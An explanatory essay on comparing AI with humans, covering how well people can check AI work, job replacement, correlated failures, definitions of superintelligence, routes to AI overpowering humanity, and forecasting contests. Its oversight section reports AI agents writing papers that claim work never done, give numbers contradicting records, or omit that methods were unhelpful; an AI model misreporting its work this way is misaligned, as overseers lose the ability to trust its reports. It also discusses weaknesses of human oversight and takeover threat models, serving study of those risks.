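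People may still be able to check the work of an AI system that outperforms them, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so a mathematician who could not have found the proof can still learn whether it is correct.

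Other work is easy to do but hard to check, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research finding that human oversight scales worst for such work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that meaningfully checking a general-purpose AI's analysis requires repeating it. The Lean proof shows that this is not true in general. But it is plausible for a summary of ten thousand pages of evidence, since the only way to know whether it omits something important may be to read the pages.

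Risk depends on the share of answers that are undetected errors, which a comparison with humans doesn't measure. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch three-quarters of its errors, so 2.5% of its answers are undetected errors. If a more accurate model is wrong only 5% of the time, but its errors are subtler and reviewers catch only a quarter of them, undetected errors rise to 3.75% of answers.

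Checking can also fail when the AI is worse than people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine AI agents each write 15 papers that followed up on scientists' unpublished ideas. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. Someone who read only the papers could easily have missed these problems.

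Even an accurate report can mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that an overseer may verify the right claim and still get a false impression from the choice of evidence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found this in agents' reports on new training methods. The reports described the methods in detail and were not directly untrue, but they omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

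Researchers on "scalable oversight" are looking for ways to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

### Jobs

An employer deciding between a worker and an AI compares what each leaves after costs:

value of the AI's work − cost of the AI, against value of the worker's work − cost of the worker.

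Suppose a worker produces $60 of value an hour and costs $40, while an AI produces $45 and costs $5. The employer nets $40 an hour from the AI and $20 from the worker, so AI can replace people even though its work is worse. An AI that outperforms people can also cost too much to replace them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

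Outperforming humans at one task is weak evidence about the rest of a job. In the OpenAI figures that Udinmwen reports, agents handled 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If the company can separate these tasks, it can give the checks to agents and keep people for the coding, so it may need fewer people. If one person has to do all three, the company still needs that person for the coding.

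Radiologists have so far kept their jobs despite AI's success at some of their tasks. CheXNet outperformed three radiologists in 2017, but only at detecting pneumonia. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an August report that AI has changed radiologists' work without replacing them, and to another on Meta's abandoned plan to use agents and cut some teams by 60%. Neither case proves that replacement is impossible, but in both, good results on separate tasks were not enough to show whether AI could replace the workers.

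Experts' forecasts also change with the wording. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a survey in which experts' median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2047, but they gave even odds of the full automation of labor only by 2116. Both dates may now be far too late. If machines did every task better and more cheaply, little would seem to remain of any job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from asking about tasks in one question and jobs in the other.

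*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of a person and an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This casts doubt on the common reassurance that a person working with an AI will beat the AI alone. Some combinations do help, but an employer can't assume that adding a person will be worth the wage.

### The safer choice

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, mention public resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans". This claim is well supported for Waymo's average mile, but that doesn't imply that Waymo's cars are safer at dusk or in a new city, or that other companies' cars are safer.

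Requiring an AI to be safer than humans in every condition would sometimes do harm. If a self-driving fleet crashes 68% less often than human drivers overall but slightly more often at dusk, banning it would cause more injuries than it prevented. Limiting it to daylight would be better than banning it or allowing it at all hours. The argument therefore requires only that the AI have no *serious* weakness. A weakness is serious if the harm it causes outweighs the gains elsewhere, falls on people who share none of those gains, or occurs in many places at once.

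Averages are especially poor at revealing failures that happen together. Suppose 1,000 human operators each have an independent 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. They will have about 20 failures a year and almost never more than 35. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI then replace them, and the copies share a fault that has a 1% chance each year of making them all fail. The AI averages ten failures a year, half as many as the humans. But in its worst 1% of years all 1,000 copies fail, while the humans average a little over 30 failures in their worst 1%.

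The AI outperforms humans on average but lacks second-order dominance. A taxi company might be able to stop its fleet after the first few crashes, but power grid operators might have no time to react.

### Overpowering humanity

An AI system can outperform every individual person without outperforming humanity as a whole, because people specialize and cooperate. On the emotion test, GPT-4o was far better than the average person, but groups of people who voted beat groups of GPT-4o runs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish intelligence from agency, resources, authority and coordination. A system could outperform every scientist yet have no money, access to equipment or permission to act. They add that not every route to catastrophe requires all of these.

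Comparing one AI with one person can also make AI look weaker than it is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that AI with only current human abilities could achieve more than humans do if it ran faster and on a much larger scale. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. After ten years at that rate, the world could run about ten billion copies for every one running today, which is more than the number of people alive.

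The relevant comparison for this argument is between all the copies working together and organized people with the tools they would really have, including other AI systems. Nobody has run a test that comes close to this comparison.

### What counts as superintelligence

Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest". Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system roughly as capable as the median person and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large groups of experts.

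| Definition | Compared with | Tasks | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | Condition-by-condition dominance by a wide margin, with a few exceptions |
| AGI | The median person | Most cognitive tasks | At least as good in most conditions |
| ASI | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all human activities | Condition-by-condition dominance, with a few exceptions |
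| Human obsolescence | The same AI with many people helping it | A general score | People add almost nothing to the average |
| Legg–Hutter score | Nobody | All computable tasks | A weighted average |

The word "virtually" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for domains in which humans still do better. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) illustrates the definition with a system that beats humans in 17 of 20 domains. Under strict dominance, that system and humans are incomparable. If people could force a conflict into one of the other three domains, they might win it.

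Genewein and colleagues take inspiration from the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence, though they do not apply it literally:

score = the sum, over all tasks, of 2^(−K) × V,

where V is the system's expected result on a task and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task that takes ten more bits to describe gets 1/1,024 of the weight. A system could therefore raise its score with many simple tasks while remaining poor at a complicated one, such as running a country. The formal measure is an average, whereas the informal definition of ASI is close to dominance.

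Genewein and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty with comparing AI to humans: people can do more with better technology, which raises the standard an AI must meet. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. To prevent this, Genewein and colleagues define the human comparison group as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform this group and finish at least about ten times as fast.

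Fixing the date of the human baseline makes sense for measuring progress, as in company thresholds, but not for the argument about AI overpowering humanity. An AI could outperform any research field equipped as it was in 2010 and still be unable to overpower people who have similar AIs on their side.

The alternative that Genewein and colleagues call "human obsolescence" avoids the problem by testing whether help from a large group of people improves an AI's performance. They consider this a higher bar, perhaps much higher. They decided against it partly because people would still have to direct such a system toward results humans value.

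Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both this and their view that advanced AI will spread slowly. A definition that specifies a group of people, a time limit and a set of tools seems coherent enough. But nobody will ever assemble tens of thousands of experts for ten years with old computers, so any claim that a system has reached superintelligence would rest on indirect evidence.

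### The case that a narrow system is enough

Sotos argues that people worried about catastrophe should pay less attention to superintelligence and more to "savants", systems that greatly exceed humans in only one or a few domains. A malicious person can supply the general intelligence and use a savant for the specialized ability. The danger then depends on what the two have access to, such as weapons or biotechnology. Sotos also points out that a system superior in virtually all domains must have savant-level ability in the dangerous ones, so the narrower threat should come first.

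A simple model supports the argument. If N people are each able to end civilization, and each does so with probability P in a given year, the median time until someone does is

ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P)) years.

With 3,000 such people, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the median is 231 years. If software spreads the ability to 30,000 people, the median falls to 23 years without any superintelligence. Adding one superintelligence with the same one-in-a-million chance to the original 3,000 people shortens the median by only 28 days.

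That last result depends heavily on giving the AI the same chance as a person. Sotos also considers an AI with a 5% chance per year, equivalent to adding about 50,000 people. Adding it to the original 3,000 would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. Sotos responds that 50,000 people with the ability are likelier and more immediate than such an AI. The model shows that risk can increase greatly without broadly superior AI, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is a minor concern, because nobody knows the real values.

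Sienicki and Sienicki agree that specialized abilities can create serious risks, particularly in systems that many organizations use or that influence critical decisions. But they caution against concluding that a system could cause extinction just because it is superhuman at something dangerous. That conclusion also requires explaining how the harm would spread, why safeguards would fail and why people could not recover.

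### Verifiable and open-ended work

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a clear test of success and its performance on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than the limits of its abilities will.

Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The agent did all the engineering without help, but when the original papers' authors reviewed the agent's papers as conference reviewers, they gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

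The agents' own automated reviews had identified many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A second run on one of the papers, with a different model and different software, reproduced nearly all these failures.

Owen and Bye found something similar when they asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper. After an adjustment for speed, the best agent achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short.

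These are real weaknesses, but each experiment compared the agents with a research team that had succeeded. Neither experiment gave a typical researcher the same question and few days, and many researchers would have failed too. The results show that the agents fell short of good published research, but not that they were worse than the average researcher. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge two further limits, that the authors knew an AI had written the papers and that there were only two papers. Showing that the chasm is *growing* will take repeated measurements of open-ended work, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to make.

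The chasm is more reassuring about some risks than others. It probably slows the full automation of AI research, which needs good judgment about what to try next. It offers less protection against cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI system that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted fixes for them. The chasm may even be bad for oversight, since open-ended work is often the hardest to check.

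Sotos gives advice similar to that of Kapoor and colleagues, despite a very different starting point. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks, and Sotos wants to limit the damage that any person or machine could do with existing technology. Both measures would help whether the threat came from a narrow or a general system.

### How long a human advantage lasts

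Forecasting shows how quickly an advantage can disappear. By spring 2026, the professionals' lead over the best bots on Metaculus had almost gone. According to Wilson, it had grown from 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 to 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected people to stay well ahead.

Skilled forecasters did not anticipate all of this. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *the ai superforecasters are here*, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that a bot had won. Events with a 15% chance do happen, so this one result doesn't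 show the forecast was bad.

AI can catch up with humans at a task without going on to outperform them by much. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be and people are already near that limit. The tie between bots and professional forecasters fits that prediction, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the question should be settled within about two years. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. The evidence there is less favorable to them, because AI raised donations about three times as much as professional canvassers did. However, giving to charity is only loosely against one's interests.

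Other gaps have also shrunk quickly. OpenAI's score on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup rose from 7.8% to 70.3% within months, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better on their research test than models of a year ago would have. But some weaknesses persist. Repeated attempts to remove KataGo's blind spots through training left new ones for attackers to find.

How much protection people's remaining advantages give depends on whether a harmful project needs AI to overcome all of them or only one. Suppose people lead in five areas, and each remaining lead has an even chance of disappearing in any given year, independently of the others. If the project needs AI to catch up in all five, the median wait is about three years. If catching up in any one is enough, the median is about ten weeks. If one general advance would close all five gaps at once, the median is a year in both cases. A safeguard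 that takes two years to build would then probably arrive too late unless work on it began while people were still ahead.
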